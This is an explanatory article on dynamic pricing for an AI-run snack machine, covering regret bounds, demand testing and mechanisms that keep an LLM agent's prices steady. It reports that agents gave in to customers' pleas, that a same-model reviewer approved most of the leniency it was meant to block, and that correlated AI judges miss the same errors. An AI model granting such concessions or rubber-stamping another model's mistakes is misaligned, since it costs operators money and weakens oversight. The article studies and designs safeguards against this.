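The snack machine's agent can use this kind of test to choose between its two demand models, A (20 − 4p) and B (14 − 2p). At $4, A predicts 4 sales a day and B predicts 6. If sales follow a Poisson distribution, a day with s sales multiplies the odds in favor of B by 1.5^s × e^(−2). A day with six sales multiplies the odds by 1.54, a day with four multiplies them by 0.69, and a day with five barely changes them.

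Suppose the agent starts with even odds. If A is right, a typical day of sales at $4 multiplies the odds in favor of A by about 1.46, so they reach 20 to 1 in about eight days. Those eight days cost $32, because the machine earns $12 a day instead of $16. If B is right, the odds reach 20 to 1 in favor of B in about seven days, and the agent gains $2 a day during the test, because the machine earns $18 a day at $4 and $16 at $3.

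A fixed eight-day test is less reliable than those odds suggest. The agent should choose model A if it sells 39 snacks or fewer in total and model B if it sells more, but it will choose the wrong model about one time in ten. Even so, an agent that would otherwise have stayed at $3 can expect to recover the cost of the test within about 20 days.

Longer tests are safer but cost more:

| Days at $4 | Chance of choosing the wrong model | Cost if A is right |
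|---|---|---|
| 8 | About 10% | $32 |
| 16 | About 4% | $64 |
| 24 | About 1% | $96 |

It is more efficient to keep the price at $4 until the odds reach 20 to 1 in either direction. The agent then chooses the wrong model at most one time in 21, and the test still lasts eight or nine days on average. This rule also prevents a reversal after a single bad day, because even if the machine sold nothing on the first day, the odds in favor of A would reach only 7.4 to 1.

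If the agent chooses A, it drops its price to $3, where both models predict 8 sales a day. The theorem requires that sales at the prices the seller charges help to identify the right curve, and sales at $3 don't. Normally, each phase corrects mistakes made in the one before, but at $3 the agent would be stuck with its mistake, at a cost of $2 a day. Choosing B by mistake is less serious, because sales at $4 continue to provide evidence.

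So the agent should require stronger evidence to drop to $3 than to stay at $4, and the strength it requires should depend on how long the machine will run. A wrong drop costs about $700 over a year. If the odds are 20 to 1 that dropping is right, the 1-in-21 chance of a mistake costs about $34 on average. Another eight days of testing would cost nearly as much, so 20 to 1 is about the right threshold for a year. Over five years, the same risk costs about $174, so the agent should keep testing until the odds are higher. The required odds grow in proportion to the time remaining, so the length of the test grows with the logarithm of that time.

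A compromise price would not help much. At $3.20 the models predict 7.2 and 7.6 sales a day, so the agent would need about 280 days to reach odds of 20 to 1. If A is right, that would cost $45 in lost profit, which is more than eight days at $4 would cost.

### Sellers without a short list

Many sellers cannot be confident that a short list of demand curves includes the right one. They may know the general form of demand, such as a straight line, but not its parameters. Broder showed that such a seller must let the number of price changes grow with log T to keep regret from growing faster than √T.

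*Dynamic Pricing with Unknown Nonparametric Demand and Limited Price Changes* (Perakis and Singhvi, 2024) reduced the number of price changes to the order of log(log T) without assuming a particular form for the demand curve. In exchange, regret can exceed √T by logarithmic factors.

Two simple schedules show how different these growth rates are. A seller that holds its first price for one day and then doubles the holding time after each change needs 8 changes to cover a year and 21 to cover three million days. A seller that holds its first price for two days and then squares the holding time after each change needs 4 changes for the year and 5 for the three million days. Most of the changes come early under either schedule, so a shop that still changes its price every few days after a year in a stable market is not following a schedule like these.

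According to *Contextual Dynamic Pricing* (2024), Broder and Rusmevichientong found that the best achievable regret grows only as log T if the possible demand curves never cross, because the seller then learns about demand at every price.

Some sellers, like the gambler in Rothschild's comparison, cannot assume that sales at one price are any guide to sales at another. In *Phase Transitions in Bandits with Switching Constraints*, Simchi-Levi and Xu (2019) calculated how much such a seller can learn with a limited number of price changes. They note that frequent changes to prices and promotions can annoy customers, harm a company's image and raise its marketing costs.

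If the seller has K prices to choose from and can change the price up to S times, the lowest achievable regret grows as T^(1/(2 − 2^(−q))), ignoring logarithmic factors, where q is (S − 1)/(K − 1) rounded down.

| Growth of regret | Changes allowed with two prices | Changes allowed with five prices | Value when T is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 1 to 4 | 1,000 |
| T^(2/3) | 2 | 5 to 8 | 100 |
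| T^(4/7) | 3 | 9 to 12 | 52 |
| T^(8/15) | 4 | 13 to 16 | 40 |
| √T | No limit | No limit | 32 |

Because of the rounding, extra changes often don't improve the growth rate. With five prices, the best achievable growth rate is the same whether the seller is allowed five changes or eight, but a ninth change improves it. To get close to √T, the seller needs about K log(log T) changes.

The row for two changes shows why a seller needs to be able to return to an old price. With two prices, a seller allowed only one change can try both but cannot go back to the first if it was better, so in the worst case its regret grows in proportion to time, T. A second change lets it go back, which reduces the regret to the order of T^(2/3). A rule that prohibited an AI shopkeeper from restoring an old price would therefore prevent thrashing but make genuine price tests much riskier.

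Jia, Li and Ravi (2023) found a similar loss for sellers who may lower their price but never raise it. Even when these sellers know the general form of demand, their regret grows faster than that of sellers who can also raise the price. At the snack machine, an agent under this rule could test $4 and then drop to $3. But if it tested $2 and found that model A was right, it could not return to $3 and would lose $4 a day.

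The comparison with Cheung and colleagues' policy also shows how many price changes a seller can avoid by using a demand model. A seller with two candidate demand curves can often do well with one change, because it can use sales at the first price to predict sales at the second, whereas one change is not enough for a seller with two prices and no model.

### When each change has a cost

A shop may face a cost for each price change, such as printing new labels or losing customers who dislike the change, rather than a limit on the number of changes. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) analyses a player who repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions, sees only the chosen action's result, and pays a fixed cost for every switch. It proves that regret grows like T^(2/3) in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors, compared with √T when switching is free.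 Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

Their result covers a harder setting than a shop with stable conditions, because an adversary may change every action's results each round. In their worst case, one action is always slightly better than the others, but the general level of results drifts over time. A player who sees a good result cannot tell whether the action was good or the general level was high. The player can compare two actions only by switching between them before the level has moved far.

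At the snack machine, the weather might play this role. If the agent charges $3 one month and $4 the next, a heatwave in the second month could make $4 look like the better price. Alternating the two prices daily would test both in nearly the same weather. Daily price reversals could therefore be part of a good experiment, if the agent planned them and stopped when it had an answer.

The exponent of 2/3 comes from a trade-off between the cost of switching to compare actions and the loss from not knowing which is better. Suppose the best action is better by a small amount g per round. Apart from logarithmic factors, the player needs about 1/g² switches to identify it. If each switch costs c, finding the best action costs c/g², while never finding it loses up to gT over T rounds. The worst case is the value of g that makes these two amounts equal, so g is (c/T)^(1/3) and the regret is about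 c^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Making each switch eight times as expensive only doubles the regret if the player switches less often.

Dekel and colleagues also showed that if an algorithm's regret, not counting switching costs, never exceeds the order of √T, some conditions force it to switch in nearly a constant share of rounds. So if the general level of demand wanders in this way, frequent price changes alone are not evidence of confusion.

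This argument cannot justify much switching at a machine whose sales vary independently from day to day. Dekel and colleagues point out that in that case a player can try each action long enough to estimate its average result, and so identify the best of k actions with at most k − 1 switches. Returning to that action may take one more switch.

They also contrast their player with one who sees what every action would have produced and can keep regret near √T even when switching is costly, because it learns about the alternatives without trying them. A shop never sees what it would have sold at another price, but a good demand model can estimate this, so an agent can learn from the sales it already has instead of paying to change its price again.

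### When demand shifts

Except for Dekel and colleagues' result, the limits described so far assume that demand stays the same. A seller that uses up its last price change and then holds its price has no protection if demand shifts afterwards. Sonnet 4.6 had this problem in Bazaar when it stuck to an $85 offer that had stopped working.

Keskin and Zeevi, in *Chasing Demand*, analysed a seller whose demand line can change in level and slope at times the seller does not know. They found, to their surprise, that sudden shifts cause smaller losses than gradual ones. A sudden shift can make all the seller's old records worthless at once, but the seller can notice it and start again, while a gradual shift may go undetected as the losses grow.

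If the snack machine's sales at $3 suddenly halved from 8 a day to 4, an agent comparing those two rates would typically reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the lower one within three days. A gradual decline is harder to detect. If average daily sales fell by half a snack each month, the machine would sell an average of 240 snacks in the first month and 225 in the second. The standard deviation of the difference is about 22, so an agent comparing the two months would usually see a decline that looked like chance. After a year, the machine would be selling only 2 snacks a day at $3. If customers' sensitivity to price had not changed, the best price would then be $2.25, and keeping it at $3 would lose $2.25 a day in profit.

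Keskin and Zeevi's seller repeatedly tests whether demand has changed in order to catch sudden shifts. If demand changes gradually, the seller either uses only sales within a moving window or gives older sales less weight.

An agent that estimates demand from too few days of sales reacts to random variation, but if it goes back too far, it relies on customers who no longer behave as they did. If it averages sales over the last w days while the true average drifts by d sales a day, random variation adds about 8/w to the squared error and old data add about (dw/2)². The total is smallest when w is the cube root of 16/d². For a decline of half a sale a month, the best window is about 39 days. If demand drifted eight times as fast, it would be about ten days. Using only yesterday's sales would make sense only if demand changed a great deal from day to day.

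A changing market also requires more experiments. Keskin and Zeevi conclude that the seller should collect more information in total than in a stable market, even though less of it remains relevant at any given time. For a market with several sudden shifts, *High-Dimensional Dynamic Pricing under Non-Stationarity* (2023) gives a limit on regret that grows, apart from other factors, with the square root of the number of shifts multiplied by T. Quadrupling the number of shifts therefore doubles the limit.

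A seller may not know how fast demand is changing, which makes it hard to choose a window or a testing schedule. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Learning and Earning with One-Point Feedback under Nonstationarity*, propose running several schedules for discarding old data, each suited to a different pace of change, and gradually favoring those that earn the most. The method learns by setting the price slightly away from its current best guess in every period, so the price never settles. No method can guarantee good results if demand can change without limit, so Yang and colleagues assume a limit on the total distance the best price can move, and the method's losses depend on that distance.

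A seller can keep learning without constantly making small price changes, and Keskin and Zeevi prefer more structured policies. They warn that earlier methods of the same general kind, which follow a local estimate of the slope of revenue, may "frequently change prices in a highly unstructured way".

Even a careful test for changes in demand can fail if the agent charges the wrong price during the test. If demand shifts from model A to model B while the snack machine is at $3, the agent can't detect the shift from its sales record. To detect it, the agent has to return to $4 from time to time and repeat the eight-day test.

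How often the agent should test depends on how likely demand is to shift. A test costs $32 if demand has not changed, and an unnoticed shift costs $2 a day. If the agent tests every D days and the daily chance of a shift is h, testing costs about 32/D dollars a day and unnoticed shifts cost about hD. The total is smallest when D is √(32/h), which is about 108 days if demand shifts about once a year and about 54 days if it shifts four times a year.

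In the first case, the agent would run about three tests a year. For each test, it would raise the price to $4, then lower it again unless the results favored model B. That makes about six price changes a year, compared with about 160 for the forgetful agent.

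## What would make an agent's decisions steadier

An agent that plans about six price changes a year has to leave its price alone on the other 359 or so days. Two kinds of mechanism could help. *Grounding* ties the price to recorded costs and sales, which gives the agent a reason to prefer one price to another. *Commitment* keeps a price in force until a stated condition is met.

### A cost ledger

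A cost ledger lists what each item costs, and the agent must read it before quoting a price. The pricing tool can enforce this by rejecting any quote until the agent has opened the ledger. The agent then knows its costs and can see how much of its margin a discount would take.

Anthropic gave Claudius a display showing what it had paid for its stock, but a price should normally depend on what replacing the item will cost. If the wholesaler raises its price to $1.40 while the machine still holds snacks bought for $1, each snack sold now costs $1.40 to replace.

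A ledger can also leave out costs that appear later. In the simulated supermarket RetailBench, low-quality goods led to more returns and worse reviews. But Zhang and colleagues report that the agents chose the cheapest supplier 56% of the time and the best one only 22%.

Even a complete ledger doesn't ensure a good price. GPT-5.5 nearly always looked up the information it needed before acting, yet its prices were off from the estimated best ones by an average of 18%. At the snack machine, an error of that size would be 54 cents and would cost about $1.16 a day.

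### A solver and an outside demand estimate

A program can do the calculation instead of the language model. In *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, Duan, Hu and Jiang (2026) built a system in which a language model questions a shop owner and fills in a table of costs, delivery times and demand. Each entry stays "undefined" until the model has a value for it. A solver then calculates what to order, and a language model explains the result.

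In tests with simulated shop owners, costs were 32% lower with this system than when GPT-4o asked the questions and made the decisions itself. Giving GPT-4o the exact parameters did not significantly improve its decisions, so its main problem was the calculation. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one that can write and run code may do much better. But a solver also helps with steadiness, because it always gives the same answer for the same inputs.

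A language model can also write the solver. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026), a model writes an algorithm once, and a program then applies it to every case. A price set this way can change only if an input changes.

The solver needs a demand estimate, and a statistical rule outside the language model can maintain one. This addresses misread noise because the rule gives each day's sales a fixed weight and ignores complaints. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) used 1,320 ordering problems to compare four ways of dividing the work. Their rule estimated demand from all past sales and then calculated an order. The table gives profits with Gemini 3 Flash as a share of what a seller would earn by serving every customer with no stock left over.

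| Who decides | Stable demand | Sudden fall in demand | Unreliable deliveries | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 80.2% | 55.7% | 15.4% | 44.5% |
| Language model alone | 65.3% | 56.7% | 35.3% | 49.4% |
| Model, after seeing the rule's order | 77.1% | 61.1% | 38.5% | 53.8% |
| Rule, using the model's forecast | 78.0% | 65.6% | 21.8% | 50.1% |

When demand was stable, the rule did best alone because the language model sometimes treated noise as a shift. When demand fell, the rule kept averaging in old sales, so adding the model's forecast helped. The model also had information that was not in the sales record, such as when people buy swimwear. On real sales data from the clothing chain H&M, with predictable deliveries, its forecasts raised the rule's score from 48.6% to 53.7%.

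The rule failed badly when a quarter of orders never arrived, because it had no way to represent a lost order. Pricing at the snack machine is more like the predictable cases, which is a reason to let the solver set the price and have the language model report holidays or office closures.

Working alone, the model also responded weakly to costs. It ended 74% of periods with stock left over when running out cost the same as overstocking, and 76% when running out cost 19 times as much. With the rule alone, that share rose from 47% to 60%.

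The evidence on pricing itself is thinner. In *Marrying Pricing and Advertising with LLMs*, Barro, Stradi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write advertisements while a separate demand model, fitted to past sales, guided the price. Revenue was 5% to 6% higher than under a reference policy in three simulated markets and 56% higher in a fourth. These gains combine the effects of better advertisements and better prices, and they don't show whether prices became steadier.

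A new shop has no sales to fit a demand model to. *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* proposes asking a language model how likely various imagined customers are to buy, then combining the answers into a distribution of demand. This method could supply a first estimate, but real sales should override it.

### Does a capable agent already have a model?

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent able to meet a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. This might make an outside demand model seem unnecessary for a capable agent.

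In their setting, each action moves the environment from one state to another with some probability P. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, and the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Someone who sees only the agent's choices can then estimate P with an error of at most √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))). If P is one half and δ is 10%, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals with 51 sub-goals and 0.05 for goals with 201.

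In the proof, the agent faces choices between two incompatible goals, and the one it pursues reveals which it is more likely to achieve. A shop owner could similarly ask a pricing agent whether it would rather bet on selling at least 8 snacks tomorrow at $3 or at least k snacks at $4. An agent that believes the earlier model A (20 − 4p) should prefer the $4 bet only if k is 4 or less, while one that believes model B (14 − 2p) should prefer it for k up to 6.

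The theorem applies to an agent that has already shown competence at many goals in the same environment, and a new shopkeeper's competence is still in doubt. It therefore does not imply that a language model good at email and programming knows the demand for snacks in a particular office. The theorem also assumes that the environment is fully visible and its rules never change, whereas customers don't reveal what they would pay and their tastes shift. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments and to agents that act at random, although random agents yield a less accurate model.

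Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent doesn't need such a model if it is concerned only with the immediate result of its action. An agent running a shop is close to this case if it tries only to please the current customer. Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the agent has a model, and the agent might not use it when someone asks for a discount.

### A record of the decision

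A decision record states the price, the reasons for it and the conditions for reconsidering it. The agent can consult the record if it forgets the decision, and can compare any new argument with the original reasons.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) tested agents playing interactive games with and without a store of commitments kept outside the language model. Agents never abandoned their plans when they had the store, but did so at essentially every step when they didn't. The result without the store comes from only two runs of one game.

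A good record also shows what depends on each decision. *DeepRewind* (2026) applies this idea to research agents. When new evidence overturns a claim, its system undoes only the work that relied on that claim. The idea goes back to the truth-maintenance systems of the 1970s, programs that stored a justification for each belief. At the snack machine, the order size depends on the price, and the price depends on cost and demand. If the cost on an invoice turns out to be a misprint, the agent should correct the cost, the price and the order, but keep its demand estimate.

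Keeping a record risks preserving a hasty decision. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) uses the term "premature commitment" for when an agent settles on one interpretation early and shuts out useful revision. If the record contains only "$3 is best", the agent can't tell whether that rests on two days of evidence or two months, so the record should include the strength of the evidence.

### Holding the price

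A hold period keeps the agent from reacting to each day's sales. In the closest test, from an earlier version of RetailBench, Zhang and colleagues varied how often agents reflected on their strategy. When three models reflected once a day instead of after every action, all three kept their stores open longer, for an average of 59 days instead of 53, but GPT-5.2 sold 29% fewer items a day.

The researchers' own design let the agent revise its strategy once a day and kept that strategy unchanged while the agent carried it out. The average rose to 63 days, but only because GPT-5.2 went from 64 to 81. The other two models did slightly worse than with daily reflection. Each figure comes from at most three runs, so these differences could be due to chance.

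*PilotRL* (2025) found the opposite on another task. A small model solving tasks in a simulated grid succeeded about 15% less often when it updated its plan every five steps instead of every step. But an agent in a grid can see at once that its path is blocked, while an agent running a snack machine learns very little from one day.

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) recommends long commitments in familiar, low-stakes settings and short ones in unfamiliar, high-stakes settings. This fits the older results on bold and cautious agents. The recommendation suggests that an agent should hold the price of an established snack for a long time and review its decisions about a new shop sooner.

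A band and a charge both prevent changes that are too small to matter. Suppose each price change costs the snack machine $2 in relabeling and annoyed customers, and a new price will last 28 days. Moving the price by x dollars to its best level gains 4x² dollars a day, or 112x² over the 28 days. This exceeds $2 only if x is more than about 13 cents. A $2 charge therefore creates a band of about 13 cents on either side of the best price, and a price inside that band should stay where it is. Leaving it there costs at most 7 cents a day.

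The band would stop an agent from drifting between $2.90 and $3.10, but not from making a large change when a noisy demand estimate moves the apparent best price from $2.47 to $4.80. A language model could exaggerate the gain to justify a change, so a program should calculate it instead. The case for bands and charges comes from theory, and no experiment appears to have imposed either on an LLM shopkeeper.

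### A separate reviewer

A reviewer can stop a bad change before it reaches customers, as long as the reviewer doesn't make the same mistakes as the agent. Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius, approved most of the leniency it was supposed to prevent. Two copies of a model share their training and any tendency to please, so they are likely to find the same bad arguments persuasive.

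Using a different company's model may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two responses was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. By one measure, the three judges provided as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

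Suppose a shop's agent would wrongly grant 10% of discount requests and the reviewer also misjudges 10%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of requests, and the reviewer catches nine in ten of the agent's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on 0.1² + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 6%, of requests, and the reviewer catches only four in ten of the agent's mistakes.

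Older models show the same pattern. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models acting as judges also overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company. A different kind of judge may not be independent either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialized judging model.

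A narrower task may make a reviewer more useful. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted 145 errors in material for two older models to review. The models caught few errors, but a one-sentence instruction to verify the content roughly doubled the number they caught. For example, a pricing reviewer could check whether a new invoice exists without seeing the customer's plea.

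People can catch mistakes that an agent misses. In a classroom experiment with 69 participants, Baek and colleagues found that people who saw the model's recommended order and its reasons before deciding scored 53.4%, compared with 48.2% when the model decided alone. People who could only give the model general guidance every four periods scored 46.4%. People therefore helped most when they made the final decision. Bichler and colleagues note that some vendors already offer agents that prepare price changes for an operator to approve. A busy operator may approve everything, so it makes sense to send only large changes for approval.

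### A procedure for the snack machine

Suppose the eight-day test at $4 supported model A. The price is $3, the unit cost is $1 and expected sales are 8 a day. The following procedure combines the mechanisms above.

1. Each morning, a program reads the cost of replacing one snack, including delivery, from the latest confirmed invoice.
2. The program records yesterday's sales and marks any day on which the machine was empty or broken.
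3. The language model looks through messages and calendars for events that affect demand, such as a closed office. It enters each event with its dates and a source that someone can check, but it cannot enter a price.
4. The program updates a sales alarm, which keeps running odds that demand has halved. If expected sales are m and actual sales are s, it multiplies the odds by e^(m/2)/2^s. It resets them to 1 if they fall below 1, and skips any day that step 2 or 3 has marked as abnormal. The alarm goes off at 1,000. A matching alarm watches for demand doubling.
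5. The program holds the price until the next scheduled test unless the replacement cost changes, an alarm goes off or a confirmed event changes demand. If none of these happens, the procedure ends for the day.
6. After an alarm, the operator checks for a fault or closure. If there is none, the program tests a second price to re-estimate demand.
7. A solver calculates the best price. The program multiplies the expected daily gain by the number of days the new price should last, up to 28, and changes the price only if the total exceeds $2.
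8. A person approves any change of more than 50 cents.
9. The program records the price, the cost, the demand estimate, the evidence for it and the date of the next test.
10. The language model can answer requests for discounts, refunds and free snacks, but only the program can grant them, under a written policy.

The alarm needs a high threshold because it runs every day. With a threshold of 1,000, false alarms will be at least 1,000 days apart on average if the demand estimate is right, and the alarm will still detect a halving of demand in about six days. With a threshold of 20, the guaranteed average gap between false alarms is only 20 days.

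The machine has two poor days, selling 5 snacks on Monday and 4 on Tuesday. These sales multiply the odds by 1.7 and then by 3.4, to 5.8. That is far below 1,000, so the price stays at $3. Two normal days of 8 sales each then return the odds to 1.

Two days with no sales would raise the odds to about 3,000 and set off the alarm. The operator should suspect a jammed machine or an unreported closure before blaming the price. Even a real halving of demand doesn't always justify a price cut. If half the staff has moved out, demand is 10 − 2p and the best price is still $3. If everyone is still there but will pay a dollar less, demand is 16 − 4p and the best price is $2.50. Both formulas predict 4 sales a day at $3, which is why step 6 tests a second price.

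**A supplier's price rise.** On Friday the wholesaler raises the unit cost to $1.40 until further notice. The program recalculates the price without waiting for the next test. The solver returns $3.20, which should earn 16 cents a day more than $3, or $4.48 over 28 days. The program therefore raises the price and lowers its sales forecast to 7.2 a day.

If the increase were expected to last only a week, the gain would be $1.12 and the price would stay at $3. The price would also stay at $3 if the cost rose only to $1.20, because the best price would then be $3.10.

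The following Monday, a customer complains that $3.20 is too much and asks for 25% off. The language model can reply sympathetically and log the complaint, but the price stays at $3.20 because the demand estimate already accounts for customers who find that price too high. A discount to $2.40 would cut the margin from $1.80 to $1. If everyone received it, daily profit would fall from $12.96 to $10.40.

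The answer would be different if the customer mentioned a new machine downstairs that sells the same snack for $2. Once the language model had confirmed this, it could record the competing machine as an event, which would reopen the pricing decision.

| Event | Does the price reopen? | Price afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of 5 and 4 | No | $3.00 |
| Unit cost rises to $1.40 indefinitely | Yes | $3.20 |
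| Customer asks for 25% off | No | $3.20 |
| Customer reports a rival, and the agent confirms it | Yes | Depends on the new demand estimate |

### Which parts have support

Experiments on agents support some parts of this procedure, while others rest on theory.

| Part | Evidence from LLM agents | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Cost ledger | Project Vend, alongside many other changes | Its separate effect on reversals |
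| Solver and outside demand estimate | Better ordering (Baek and colleagues, Duan and colleagues) and higher revenue in simulated pricing (Barro and colleagues) | Fewer price reversals |
| Decision record | A few runs of a game (*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*) | Its effect in a shop |
| Hold period | Mixed results in a simulated supermarket and a grid | The right length for a price |
| Band and charge | None reported | The whole benefit |
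| Sales alarm | None reported | Its benefit to an agent, although the statistics are standard |
| Human approval | Better orders in a classroom experiment (Baek and colleagues) | Its value for prices |

In beer-game experiments by Long and colleagues, a spending cap lowered costs when repeated voting had failed to steady the orders. This adds support for limits that a program enforces, but nobody has tested the full procedure.

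Step 3 is its most exposed part, because the language model still has discretion there. A model that tends to agree with customers could record a competitor that a customer made up as a confirmed event, and so reopen the price. Designers could test for this by sending the agent a mix of true news, false news and simple pleas, and counting how often each kind reopens the price.
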